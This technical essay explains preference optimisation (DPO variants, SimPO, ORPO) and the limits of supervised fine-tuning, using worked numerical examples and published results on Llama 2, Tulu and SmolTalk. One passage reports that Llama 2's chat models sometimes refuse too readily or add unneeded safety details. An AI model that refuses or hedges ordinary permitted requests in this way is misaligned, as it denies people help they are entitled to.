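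Updating the reference weakens the anchor to the SFT model, just as reference resets do in RLHF. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, point out that every reset also returns the weights of all the pairs to about 0.5, so frequent resets give useful and useless pairs similar weights. They propose using the reference to tell those pairs apart. Their method trains the SFT model with DPO or a similar method, then uses the result as the reference for training the original SFT model again on the same data.

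Suppose the SFT model's odds for a pair are 1:3, and β = 1. If the first round of training raised them to 3:1, the pair starts the second round with a weight of 0.90. If the first round lowered them to 1:9, the weight is 0.25. With the new reference, the pairs that the model learned best in the first round get the most weight. On Llama 3.2 models with three billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with seven billion, Pan and colleagues report average gains of 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark.

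Pre-DPO needs two training runs but no outside model. The weights it gives to pairs in the second run depend on the model trained in the first. It reduces the weight of pairs that are hard to learn, whether because their labels are wrong or because they teach something the model badly needs.

### Training without a reference

Removing the reference eliminates the mismatch between reward and policy, because the loss can then use the policy's own probabilities. It also means that developers don't have to run a second model during training. SimPO (simple preference optimisation) uses the average log-probability per token:

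$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

Dividing by length matters because there is no longer a reference policy to cancel the effect of length. Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens and a log-probability of −160, and the rejected answer has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −100. The rejected answer is more likely overall, but the preferred one has a higher average log-probability per token, −0.8 compared with −1.0. The training objective also includes a target margin, γ, by which the policy should favour the preferred answer.

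ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) replaces the reference policy with SFT. It adds the cross-entropy loss on the preferred answer to a loss that compares the preferred and rejected answers. The cross-entropy loss pushes up the preferred answer's own probability, which DPO doesn't guarantee. SimPO doesn't include this loss, and Pan and colleagues describe SimPO as less robust than DPO and more prone to making the model forget earlier skills.

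ORPO had seemed to beat DPO in a comparison with Zephyr, a DPO model trained with β = 0.1. When Liu and colleagues tuned β, their DPO version of Mistral scored 16.25, compared with 14.7 for ORPO. Their result shows that the earlier comparison put DPO at a disadvantage. But they took ORPO's score from a public leaderboard without retraining the model, and they chose β using the same benchmark they report, so the 1.55-point gap doesn't settle which method is better.

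For a cleaner comparison, they kept the form of the DPO loss and changed only the reward. With the policy's own log-probability as the reward and no reference, Mistral scored 12.84 and its answers averaged 745 tokens, about twice as long as with DPO. They show that this objective rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely instead of for staying near the SFT model. Another version scored 13.63 using, as its reference, the probability a fixed model gives the answer without the prompt. A reference therefore helped when nothing else replaced it.

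SimPO's length adjustment and margin may be an adequate replacement for the reference policy. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B with SimPO and with DPO (β = 0.01) from the same SFT checkpoint. SimPO scored 28.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 19.4. SimPO has no reference policy, but it still starts from the SFT model, so the quality of that checkpoint matters as much as it does for DPO.

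### Whether SFT and DPO learn the same reward

The main claim of Wang and colleagues is that SFT also learns an implicit reward, of the same kind as DPO's. They begin with imitation: find a policy whose behaviour matches the demonstrations, according to some measure of divergence, with a KL penalty for leaving the base model. A known result turns this into a search over rewards. For whole answers, it is

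$$\min_r\left\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\big[f^*(-r)\big]+\max_\pi\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right\}$$

where $f^*$ is a function that depends on the chosen divergence. The inner maximisation is the RLHF objective, and its highest value is $\beta\log Z$. Wang and colleagues choose a divergence called total variation and take $f^*(t)=t$. Replacing $r$ with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$ then makes the $Z$ terms cancel, as they do in DPO:

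$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[\log\pi(y\mid x)]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$$

Training can't change the part that contains the reference, so it has no effect on the gradient. What remains is the SFT loss.

The algebra is correct, but the assumption about $f^*$ is restrictive. For total variation, $f^*(t)=t$ holds only between −½ and ½, and the function is infinite outside that range. The rewards of any two answers can therefore differ by at most 1. Suppose SFT raises answer A in the sky example from 0.40 to 0.90 and shrinks the others in proportion. The implicit rewards then differ by 2.6β, which exceeds the limit at β = 1 but not at β = 0.1. So the equivalence holds only when the KL penalty is weak enough for how far SFT moves the model.

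Another assumption is that the starting policy is already optimal for some reward. This is harmless, because the base model is optimal for a reward that treats all answers equally. The researchers also argue that a model's raw token scores estimate the reward still to come. As evidence, they show that different models rank the steps of mathematical solutions in similar orders. But the closest agreement was among four models trained from the same base model on parts of the same dataset, and these models would probably agree even if their scores didn't estimate future reward.

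SFT and DPO also have "the same reward" only in the sense that they share a formula, and the reward functions they produce are different. SFT's implicit reward measures change from the base model, while DPO's measures change from the SFT model. Suppose the base model gives an answer a probability of 0.01, SFT raises it to 0.40 and DPO raises it to 0.70. The answer's implicit reward is 3.7β for SFT and 0.56β for DPO. DPO also learns from rejected answers, which SFT does not.

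If the reference policy drops out of the SFT gradient, nothing in SFT keeps the model close to its base. Wang and colleagues therefore tried smaller steps as a crude way to keep it close, cutting the SFT learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Llama-3-8B and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for Mistral-7B. The table shows the AlpacaEval 2 scores.

| Model | SFT learning rate | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
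| Llama-3-8B | Usual | 5.8 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Lower | 6.3 | 19.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Usual | 5.7 | 15.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Lower | 6.7 | 21.5 |

Small gains after SFT became larger ones after DPO. Wang and colleagues also tried SFT losses based on other divergences, which keep the reference policy in the gradient. On Mistral, one of these losses lowered the score after SFT from 6.7 to 6.2 but raised the score after DPO from 21.5 to 23.1. The best SFT score can therefore mislead outside mathematics accuracy tests as well.

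These results fit the theory, but they have other possible explanations. Gentler SFT could also help by leaving the model less overconfident, as Kang and colleagues' experiments suggest. The models trained at the usual learning rate were public checkpoints from another project, so differences in training code may have contributed. The benefit also depended on which preference optimisation method followed SFT. On Arena-Hard, the lower SFT learning rate raised Mistral's score after DPO from 11.7 to 21.6, but reduced its score after SimPO from 22.6 to 14.9.

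## What the SFT loss rewards and what it ignores

RLHF and DPO reshape the SFT model's distribution over answers. Part of the unevenness in that distribution comes from the SFT loss, which is lowest when the model gives each kind of answer as often as the demonstration writers do.

### Matching the writers' frequencies

The argument assumes that demonstrations vary in quality. Suppose 100 people each answer "Why is the sky blue?" Of their answers, 40 are similar to A, 30 to B, 20 to C and 10 to D.

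The next premise is that cross-entropy is lowest when the model reproduces these frequencies. If $q(y)$ is the share of writers who give answer $y$, the average loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log\pi(y)=H(q)+D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ depends only on the writers, so training can't change it. The KL divergence is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the writers' frequencies. So a perfectly trained SFT model gives A 40% of the time and the answer that the sky reflects the oceans 10% of the time.

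The loss at that optimum is 1.28. A model that gave answer A 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time would be far more useful, but its loss would be 2.78. Further SFT on the same demonstrations would make it give the padded, confusing and false answers more often.

The same reasoning covers unevenness between prompts. If the writers explain capital cities well and mirrors badly, so does the ideal model.

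This argument is idealised, because real datasets usually contain one answer to each prompt, and a model can minimise the loss on those answers by memorising them. The frequencies matter for the loss on new demonstrations from the same writers, which a model can lower only by generalising from similar prompts. Developers can weaken the first premise by filtering or rewriting the demonstrations. If all 100 people wrote like A, the ideal model would too. So the loss reproduces unevenness already in the data.

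### Forward and reverse KL

The SFT loss contains a forward KL divergence, meaning that the writers' distribution comes first and the model's second. The penalty in RLHF is a reverse KL, with the policy first. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) sets out both objectives, with the SFT objective averaged over the demonstrations and the RLHF objective over the policy's own answers.

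Both orders give zero for a perfect match but different values for imperfect models. For example, one model of the 100 writers might nearly always give answer A, as above, while another copies their mixture of answers 80% of the time and produces nonsense the other 20%. Suppose the writers and the first model produce such nonsense once in a million answers.

| Model | Forward KL (as in SFT) | Reverse KL |
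|---|---|---|
| A 97% of the time, each other answer 1% | 1.50 | 0.77 |
| Writers' mixture 80% of the time, nonsense 20% | 0.22 | 2.26 |

The model that gives nonsense to one reader in five scores much better on forward KL than the other model. Forward KL averages over the writers' answers, so it penalises a model heavily for giving any of those answers too little probability, and only lightly for adding answers that no writer would give. Reverse KL averages over the model's answers instead, so the heavy penalty falls on nonsense and the light one on missing answers. The SFT loss therefore tends to make a model that can't match the writers exactly spread its probability too widely.

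Developers can't simply switch to reverse KL when they train on demonstrations, because they would need to know how likely the writers were to produce each text the model generates. Demonstrations don't provide those probabilities. A reward model scores the generated texts instead.

### Mistakes that cost the same

Stiennon and colleagues gave three reasons why a model trained to imitate human text may still write badly. The first is that maximum likelihood, the principle behind cross-entropy, does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym.

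Suppose a demonstration includes the statement that air "scatters" blue light, and the model gives that word a probability of 0.6. The loss on the word is 0.51, whether the remaining 0.4 goes to "spreads", which would do just as well, or to "absorbs", which is false. Over many demonstrations, the loss does favour "spreads" over "absorbs", because some writers will use "spreads" and few will use "absorbs". But it favours words according to how often people write them, so it also favours a common false statement over a true one that people rarely write.

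The loss is also summed over tokens, so a small improvement in style across many tokens can outweigh a large improvement in accuracy on one. Suppose a single token determines whether a 200-token answer is correct. Making each of the other 199 tokens 1% more likely lowers the loss by about 1.98, while raising the probability of the decisive token from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers it by only 0.68.

Stiennon and colleagues found that log-probability under their supervised models was a poor guide to quality. When labellers compared two summaries from the preference-trained models, they preferred the more probable one at most half the time. Larger supervised models didn't reliably do better. The reward models matched the labellers' choices 62% of the time. They could also detect small but important changes. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward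 model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

Preference training has a milder version of the same problem, because a preference pair records which answer is better but not by how much. Amini and colleagues address this in DPO by subtracting an offset from the gap in implicit reward:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,d_\theta(y_w)-\beta\,d_\theta(y_l)-\Delta\big)$$

The offset Δ grows with the difference between the two answers' scores. When the model's implicit rewards for the answers are one point apart in the right direction, the loss is 0.31 with an offset of zero and 1.31 with an offset of two, so training keeps widening the gap for pairs where the worse answer is much worse. In tests that steered GPT-2 Large towards positive film reviews, most of the best trade-offs between reward and KL divergence came from models trained with the offset. The method needs scores as well as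 preference labels, and many preference datasets don't include scores.

### Poor demonstrations

The second reason, which follows from the frequency argument, is that training rewards a model for putting probability on every human demonstration, including the bad ones. For example, Stiennon and colleagues found that in a standard dataset of CNN and Daily Mail news articles, labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summary. A model that imitated those references perfectly would therefore write summaries that labellers liked less than the article's first three sentences.

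They chose Reddit posts instead, filtered them for quality, and still found the human summaries mediocre. Labellers rated summaries from one to seven for coverage of the post, accuracy, coherence and overall quality.

| Source of the summary | Share with top marks overall |
|---|---|
| People who wrote the posts | 23% |
| Supervised model, 6.7 billion parameters | 20% |
| Preference-trained model, 6.7 billion parameters | 45% |

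The supervised model earned the top score about as often as the people it imitated. The preference-trained model earned it about twice as often and did better on all four scales, especially coverage. This agrees with the team's head-to-head comparisons, in which a small preference-trained model did better than a much larger supervised one.

These results from 2020 are good evidence that preference training can produce better outputs than the demonstrations. They are weaker evidence against the SFT loss, because the two methods had different data. The labellers who made the comparisons had detailed instructions and regular feedback from the researchers, while Reddit users wrote the demonstrations without that guidance. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours, and the team couldn't afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations. SFT on such demonstrations might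 have closed some of the gap.

### Errors that compound

The third reason is that the model predicts each token from a human's earlier tokens during SFT, but from its own when it answers a question. One odd word can produce a half-finished sentence unlike anything in the demonstrations. The model's next prediction is then less reliable, which makes further odd words more likely.

If the model has a 0.1% chance per token of going astray and can never recover, the share of spoiled answers grows quickly with length:

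$$1-0.999^{100}=10\%,\qquad 1-0.999^{500}=39\%,\qquad 1-0.999^{2000}=86\%$$

To spoil only 1% of 500-token answers, the model would need an error rate of about 0.002% per token.

Researchers first studied this problem in machines that copy an expert's actions, such as driving. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that if a learner trained by ordinary supervised learning errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert meets, its total penalty over $H$ steps can exceed the expert's by as much as order $\varepsilon H^2$. One factor of $H$ appears because each step is another chance to err, and the other because a mistake can ruin every step after it. If each token has a 0.01% chance of error and one error spoils the rest of the answer, a 500-token answer contains about 12 spoiled tokens on average, and a 1,000-token answer contains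 about 48, roughly four times as many.

A different analysis suggests that length need not matter so much. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, draw on a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues, which treats the whole answer as a single action with one reward between 0 and 1. Suppose the demonstrator always answers as well as possible and is one of a limited set of policies, $\Pi$. After $m$ demonstrations, maximum likelihood falls short of the demonstrator by an amount of the order of

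$$\frac{\log|\Pi|}{m}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the set. The length of the answer doesn't appear.

The two results are compatible because Ross and Bagnell fix the error rate per step and lengthen the task, while Foster and colleagues fix the number of demonstrations and the set of policies. The SFT loss is a sum over the whole answer, so a low total on long answers implies a very low error rate per token. If training reduces the chance of an error anywhere in the answer to 5%, the chance per token is about 0.01% for a 500-token answer and 0.0025% for a 2,000-token answer.

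But length can still matter, because longer answers may require a richer set of policies, which makes $|\Pi|$ larger, and a real model may be unable to match the writers exactly with any setting of its parameters. The 39% figure assumes that errors are permanent and equally likely at every token, so it illustrates what could happen and isn't a forecast for any particular model. Many departures from the demonstrations are harmless, and a language model can correct itself in the next sentence. If it recovered from nine in ten mistakes, the share of spoiled 500-token answers would fall from 39% to about 5%. A model learns little about recovery from polished demonstrations, though, because their writers removed the mistakes before submitting them.

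Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train over several rounds of interaction, moving gradually from the expert's policy to the learner's. They tested it on Mario Bros. and a racing game. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) developed the approach further, again starting from the observation that a learner's earlier predictions determine what it sees next. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) explains that a learner that acts during training meets the situations its mistakes lead to and can learn to recover. RLHF has this advantage over SFT because it trains on texts the policy wrote. For this reason, Stiennon and colleagues expected feedback to matter most for long texts.

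### Low temperature as a remedy

One might object that developers don't have to sample at random. In the sky example, always taking the most likely answer would give A every time, so the poor demonstrations would do no harm.

Greedy decoding doesn't do that, because it chooses one token at a time. Suppose answer A begins with "Air", B and C both begin with "Light", and D begins with "The". The probabilities of the first word are then 0.40 for "Air", 0.50 for "Light" and 0.10 for "The". Greedy decoding chooses "Light" and then continues with B, which is more likely than C by three to two. The reader always gets B, the padded answer, even though A is the most likely of the four.

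Searching for the most probable whole answer would avoid this. Beam search approximates that by extending several partial texts at once and keeping the most probable. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that such methods often improve quality, but say they can also cause repetition and other unwanted effects. The most probable answer is also only the one that writers give most often, so if most of them pad their answers, it will be padded. If most of them misunderstand mirrors, lowering the temperature makes the model more likely to repeat their mistake.

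The summarisation experiments test this remedy, since the team used temperature zero for every model in its final evaluations. That setting had worked better than higher temperatures and than nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens. The supervised model still earned top marks for only 20% of its summaries. Temperature zero involves no random draws, so they can't explain the gap between 20% and 45%. Choosing the supervised model's most probable token at each step often produced summaries that weren't very good.

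### Many correct answers

Joshi and colleagues question the frequency argument's assumption that copying the writers' habits is a sound way to match their quality. A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording and punctuation, and a user needs only one of them. Learning which solutions are correct may be much easier than learning how often each writer uses each one. If a question has ten correct answers, there are 1,023 possible sets of answers that a writer might choose from evenly, and the set can change from question to question.

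Maximum likelihood can provably fail when the learner knows only that the correct marking scheme is one of a small set. Suppose there are two possible schemes. The strict one accepts only answers like A, and the lenient one also accepts answers like D. The strict scheme is right, and every demonstration resembles A. No demonstration contradicts the lenient scheme, so the learner can't rule it out. A model that memorised the training answers but gave D to every new question would tie with a model that always gave A for the highest possible likelihood on the training set. A more cautious learner would give A, which both schemes accept.

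Joshi and colleagues construct a learner that succeeds in this setting. The number of demonstrations it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible standards, however many correct answers each question has. Their result is about worst-case guarantees. Real SFT starts from a pretrained model, which is unlikely to memorise the training set and answer everything else wrongly, so the theorem doesn't show that SFT fails this way in practice. Their learner is also guaranteed only to do almost as well as the demonstrator, so with demonstrations of mixed quality it could still give answers of mixed quality.

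*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) complicates the case against likelihood. It keeps the logarithm but applies it to the probability that the model's answer is correct, $p$, instead of the probability of a particular text. Ordinary RL with verifiable rewards maximises the average of $p$ over prompts, while this method maximises the average of $\log p$.

The difference affects how evenly a model performs across prompts. Suppose one model answers the France question well 95% of the time and the mirror question 5% of the time, while another answers each well 50% of the time. The average of $p$ is 0.5 for both, so ordinary RL scores them equally. The average of $\log p$ is −1.52 for the first and −0.69 for the second, so the new objective scores the second model higher. The new objective's gradient multiplies each prompt's contribution by $1/p$, which for the first model is about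 1.05 on the France question and 20 on the mirror question.

The method can't compute $p$ exactly and instead uses the series

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

where $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail. Keeping only the first term gives ordinary RL, and each further attempt per prompt allows the method to include another term. In practice, it averages the gradient over the successful attempts alone, where basic RL divides by the total number of attempts. The paper reports that on mathematics the trained models needed up to 20 times fewer samples than GRPO models for comparable performance when a perfect checker picked out the correct ones.

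SFT on the model's own correct answers would produce the exact gradient of $\log p$. So maximum likelihood can work well when a checker has removed the wrong answers first, but ordinary SFT raises the likelihood of every demonstration, good or bad. The new objective depends on a program that can mark an answer right or wrong, and it is harder to build one that judges whether an explanation is clear.

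### Diversity after SFT and after RLHF

If SFT copies the spread of the writers' answers and RLHF shifts probability towards high rewards, an RLHF model's answers should be less varied than the SFT model's. In the sky example, the entropy falls from 1.28 for the SFT model to 0.74 for the optimal policy at β = 1.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) looked for this narrowing in seven-billion-parameter LLaMA models trained on the same Reddit summaries. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1 and measured how much the summaries varied in wording, in meaning (by comparing numerical representations of the sentences) and in logical content (by counting contradictions). The RLHF model's summaries of a given post varied much less in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, but there was no meaningful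 difference on the logical measure.

RLHF also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike. Picking the best of 16 SFT samples with the reward model didn't have this effect, so the reward model can't be the whole explanation. RL training itself seems to encourage a similar style across posts.

In the experiment, raising the KL coefficient β lowered both performance and the variety of summaries for a given post. It should have restored some variety, since the exact solution moves back towards the SFT model as β rises. Kirk and colleagues don't explain the result, but it is another sign that trained policies can differ from the exact solution. They found no meaningful differences in variety on general instructions, possibly because their measures suit short texts. RLHF gave better answers than SFT, including on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and its performance fell less than SFT's on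 the hardest of these.

SFT can reduce the variety of a model's output. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished answers, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested larger models and compared each before and after SFT, using Alpaca, a set of general instructions with example answers. The table covers three base models on short writing tasks. Overlap is Self-BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases the answers to one prompt share, from 0 to 100. An AI judge scored quality from 0 to 5.

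| Model | Overlap (quality) before SFT | After ordinary SFT | After SFT with the TOFU loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B | 12.7 (3.8) | 44.5 (4.2) | 21.2 (4.0) |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.9 (3.8) | 45.0 (4.3) | 21.3 (4.1) |
| Pythia 12B | 8.4 (2.6) | 35.9 (3.8) | 16.1 (3.5) |

Ordinary SFT made the answers better and much more alike. Three other models, which had already been through some post-training, showed the same pattern, except that overlap fell slightly, from 24.9 to 22.3, when Qwen3-8B wrote short stories. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the drop to the model's earlier training, which made it try to reason step by step even when writing fiction.

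We should expect some narrowing from the frequency argument alone, because a set of demonstrations covers far less than the web text a base model imitates. But Klypa and Cherednichenko think SFT narrows the model further. They propose that the model neglects rare patterns in the demonstrations and forgets some of what it learned in pretraining. Neglecting rare patterns would keep it from matching the writers' frequencies, so a real SFT model may give the most common kind of answer even more often than the writers did.

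The TOFU loss addresses both problems. It counters neglect by giving more weight to demonstration tokens to which the model assigns low probability. It counters forgetting by sharpening the model's probabilities with a temperature below 1 before computing the cross-entropy. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, raw probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 become 0.90 and 0.10. Because the loss is computed from the sharpened probabilities, training puts less pressure on the model to become overconfident. Each technique alone also reduced overlap compared with ordinary SFT. This supports the proposed causes but doesn't prove them, since almost any flatter distribution would produce more varied text.

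More variety can mean more false answers. In the sky example, if each answer is treated as one choice, a model trained to the exact optimum with probabilities sharpened at a temperature of 0.5 would give the false answer D 16% of the time, compared with 10% for the writers. Klypa and Cherednichenko found no loss of accuracy on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, but those tests don't measure how often a model states a falsehood in its own words.

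The mathematics results show the trade-off more clearly. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 88.0% of problems in at least one attempt after training with TOFU, compared with 81.7% after ordinary SFT. But its average success rate on a single attempt was 46.8% with TOFU and 60.1% with ordinary SFT, so a user who asks once would be better off with the ordinary SFT model. The TOFU model might be the better starting policy for RL, but Klypa and Cherednichenko didn't train either model further to find out.

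## Clarity: differences between the writers of demonstrations

An ideal SFT model gives each kind of answer as often as the demonstration writers do. In the earlier example, a hundred writers all answered the same question, but in practice developers collect demonstrations from hired annotators, several vendors, public datasets and other models. These sources differ in how clearly they explain things and in which prompts they cover. An SFT model may therefore explain one topic well and another badly, even if it has learned the facts of both.

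### Why clarity varies from prompt to prompt

Let $q_s(y\mid x)$ be the probability that source $s$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The SFT loss on new demonstrations is lowest when the model reproduces the mixture

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_s P(s\mid x)\,q_s(y\mid x),\qquad P(s\mid x)\propto P(s)\,P(x\mid s)$$

Here $P(s)$ is the source's share of all the demonstrations, and $P(x\mid s)$ is how often its prompts look like $x$. Together they determine $P(s\mid x)$, the chance that a demonstration with this prompt came from source $s$. The model doesn't see who wrote each demonstration, but it can lower its loss by using the prompt's topic and wording as clues.

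Suppose two vendors each supply half of the demonstrations. Vendor 1's writers explain things clearly 70% of the time and vendor 2's only 10%, so the average is 40%, as in the sky example.

| What the prompt reveals | Chance that vendor 1 wrote such a demonstration | Chance of a clear answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 40% |
| A topic that vendor 1 mostly covered | 90% | 64% |
| A topic that vendor 2 mostly covered | 10% | 16% |
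| A phrase three times as common in vendor 1's prompts | 75% | 55% |
| A phrase three times as common in vendor 2's prompts | 25% | 25% |

In the last two rows, rephrasing the same question could more than halve the chance of a clear answer. The opening words of an answer can also affect the clarity of the rest. If the model happens to sample an opening that mostly vendor 2's writers use, the rest of the answer becomes more likely to follow their style.

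Real demonstrations contain many such clues. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) includes examples in which the same annotator wrote both the prompt and the answer, so an annotator's way of phrasing questions appears alongside their way of explaining. Topic and tone also go together. One helpfulness example is a rhyming poem about the first ten chemical elements, while a safety example responds to a request for a brutal, sweary roast with a refusal and advice on constructive feedback. The developers acknowledge that Llama 2's chat models sometimes refuse too readily or add too many safety details. The style of the safety demonstrations may have spread to harmless prompts, although preference training for safety could have had the same effect.

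In public datasets, other models often write the demonstrations. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) examined two large open sets of demonstrations, the Tulu 3 set with about 940,000 examples and SmolTalk with about 1.1 million. In SmolTalk, the model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct generated subsets for summarising, rewriting and following constraints, while much of the mathematics came from existing collections. A request for a summary in SmolTalk therefore strongly suggests that the response will be in Qwen's style.

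The two datasets also contain different mixes of tasks. Conversational tasks (editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice) make up about 10% of Tulu and 30% of SmolTalk, while mathematics makes up 36% of Tulu and 23% of SmolTalk. A developer who simply combined the datasets would get nearly 80% of the conversational examples from SmolTalk, but more than half of the mathematics from Tulu.

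Badly worded prompts are another problem. Djuhera and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct label and rate the examples, and it rated about 10% of the prompts in each dataset poor or very poor because they were unclear or lacked context. In single-turn examples, these prompts usually had lower-rated answers, and a model that learns this pattern will answer a vague question worse than it could. Longer conversations often had good answers despite a poor opening prompt, since later turns tended to clear up the confusion, but 95% of Tulu's examples have only one turn.

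These figures show that prompts and sources are correlated. Whether trained models respond to the correlation is less certain, and direct tests are hard to find. One test would be to train a model on physics answers from one source and medical answers from another with a distinct style, then train a second model with the topics swapped. If the styles swapped too, the explanation would be right. Without such a test, the explanation is an inference from the loss, though a fairly safe one, because a model that didn't use the correlation would predict the demonstrations less well.

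### Llama 2's vendors and annotators

The Llama 2 team began SFT with public instruction data and found that many third-party datasets lacked diversity and quality, especially for dialogue. They replaced millions of these examples with a much smaller number from their own vendors, stopping at 27,540 demonstrations, and report that results improved notably. They compare this with LIMA, a 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues, which also found that a limited set of clean examples can be enough for high quality.

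Even among paid suppliers, Touvron and colleagues saw marked differences in model performance depending on the annotation platform and vendor. They give no figures, so readers cannot tell how large the differences were or whether they concerned clarity.

Djuhera and colleagues measured differences between datasets by training the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, with the same settings on Tulu, SmolTalk and an older dataset called Orca.

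| Benchmark | Tulu | SmolTalk | Orca |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 46.4 | 55.7 | 52.1 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 74.1 | 74.5 | 57.7 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 58.5 | 54.5 | 51.4 |
| Average of 14 benchmarks | 50.3 | 51.4 | 47.7 |

The averages are fairly close, but gaps on single benchmarks reach 17 points. None of these benchmarks measures clarity, but they show that the choice of demonstrations can make a model better at one task and worse at another. This is a large-scale form of unevenness between prompts.

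To check the quality of their data, the Llama 2 team compared 180 human-written answers with answers sampled from the SFT model. They were surprised to find that the model's answers were often competitive, and concluded that annotators' time would be better spent comparing answers than writing more of them.

The check used fewer than 1% as many examples as the dataset contains, and the team doesn't report how often the model's answer was better. A tie would also follow from the frequency argument, and it matches what Stiennon and colleagues found in summarisation. The tie shows that more demonstrations of the same quality would probably add little, but it doesn't show what better demonstrations would do.

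Touvron and colleagues give two reasons for the limits of SFT. One is that even skilled annotators vary a great deal in how they write, and the model learns all of this variation, including the "tail-end of poorly executed annotation". The other is that the best annotators' writing ability caps the model's performance.

The explanation of the tail follows from the loss. The ceiling is less certain, because a model can pool the strengths of many writers. If ten writers each get a different tenth of the facts wrong, nine of them are right on every question. A model that learns how often they give each answer and always picks the most common one would make no mistakes, so it would be more accurate than any of the writers. Pooling helps less with clarity, because a good explanation depends on which points it makes and in what order, and a blend of ten explanations may be worse than the best one.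 The ceiling is a reasonable rule of thumb for writing, but the team didn't test it.

### What preference training removes

The team's main evidence for preference training is a plot of answer scores from successive versions of the chat model, starting with SFT models. As training proceeds, the worst answers gradually disappear and the whole distribution shifts towards higher scores.

The exact solution to the RLHF objective predicts this pattern. In the sky example at β = 1, the false answer D keeps 9% of its original probability, the confusing answer C keeps 25%, and the padded answer B keeps 68%. Training therefore removes the worst answers faster than the mediocre ones.

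A rise in reward-model scores is weak evidence by itself, because training aims to raise them. The plot is more useful for showing that the rise happens mostly at the bottom of the range.

Touvron and colleagues also tested whether preference training removes variety that users want. They took ten factual prompts, such as questions about capital cities, and ten creative ones, such as requests for a poem. They sampled 25 answers to each prompt at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5 and measured how much the wording overlapped. On creative prompts, raising the temperature still produced more varied answers after preference training, much as it did for the SFT model. On factual prompts, raising the temperature had less effect with each new version, and the model kept giving the same answer.

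This selective narrowing is desirable, and the reward explains it. If four poems are equally good, the optimal policy leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, but if only one answer to a factual question scores well, that answer gets most of the probability. The result is only suggestive because there were just ten prompts of each kind. The measure also covers consistency rather than correctness, so a model that always named the wrong capital would look as consistent as one that always named the right one.

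Selection can also weaken useful skills. The third RLHF version of Llama 2 learned only from the best answers of the version before it, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. The team reports that adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed the problem, but gives no figures.

### Comparing and writing

The case for moving annotators from writing responses to comparing them depends on annotators being more consistent at comparing than at writing. Touvron and colleagues say only that this is "arguably" true. Stiennon and colleagues measured consistency in comparing but not in writing. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, where random guessing would have given 50%. The margins of error were two and four points respectively, so labellers didn't clearly agree with researchers more often than researchers agreed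 with one another.

Both figures come from pairs of summaries by one small supervised model. Agreement varied widely with the pair and the labeller:

- It fell to about 65% when the least proficient labellers compared two high-temperature summaries from the same preference-trained model.
- It rose to about 85% when the most proficient labellers compared a supervised model's summary with a human one.
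- Researchers who discussed a comparison with each other agreed about 95% of the time.

Nobody in that project measured how consistently people write, so the figures don't show whether people write or judge pairs more reliably. Consistency is also hard to compare across the two tasks, because opposite votes on the same pair can't both be right, while very different explanations of the sky can be equally clear.

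The stronger argument for comparisons is that preference training strengthens the majority view, while SFT copies the split between writers. If 77% of writers explain something clearly and 23% don't, SFT teaches the model to be unclear 23% of the time. If 77% of judges prefer the clear explanation, the reward model scores it about 1.2 points higher. Starting from equal probabilities, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 then gives the clear explanation 92% of the time.

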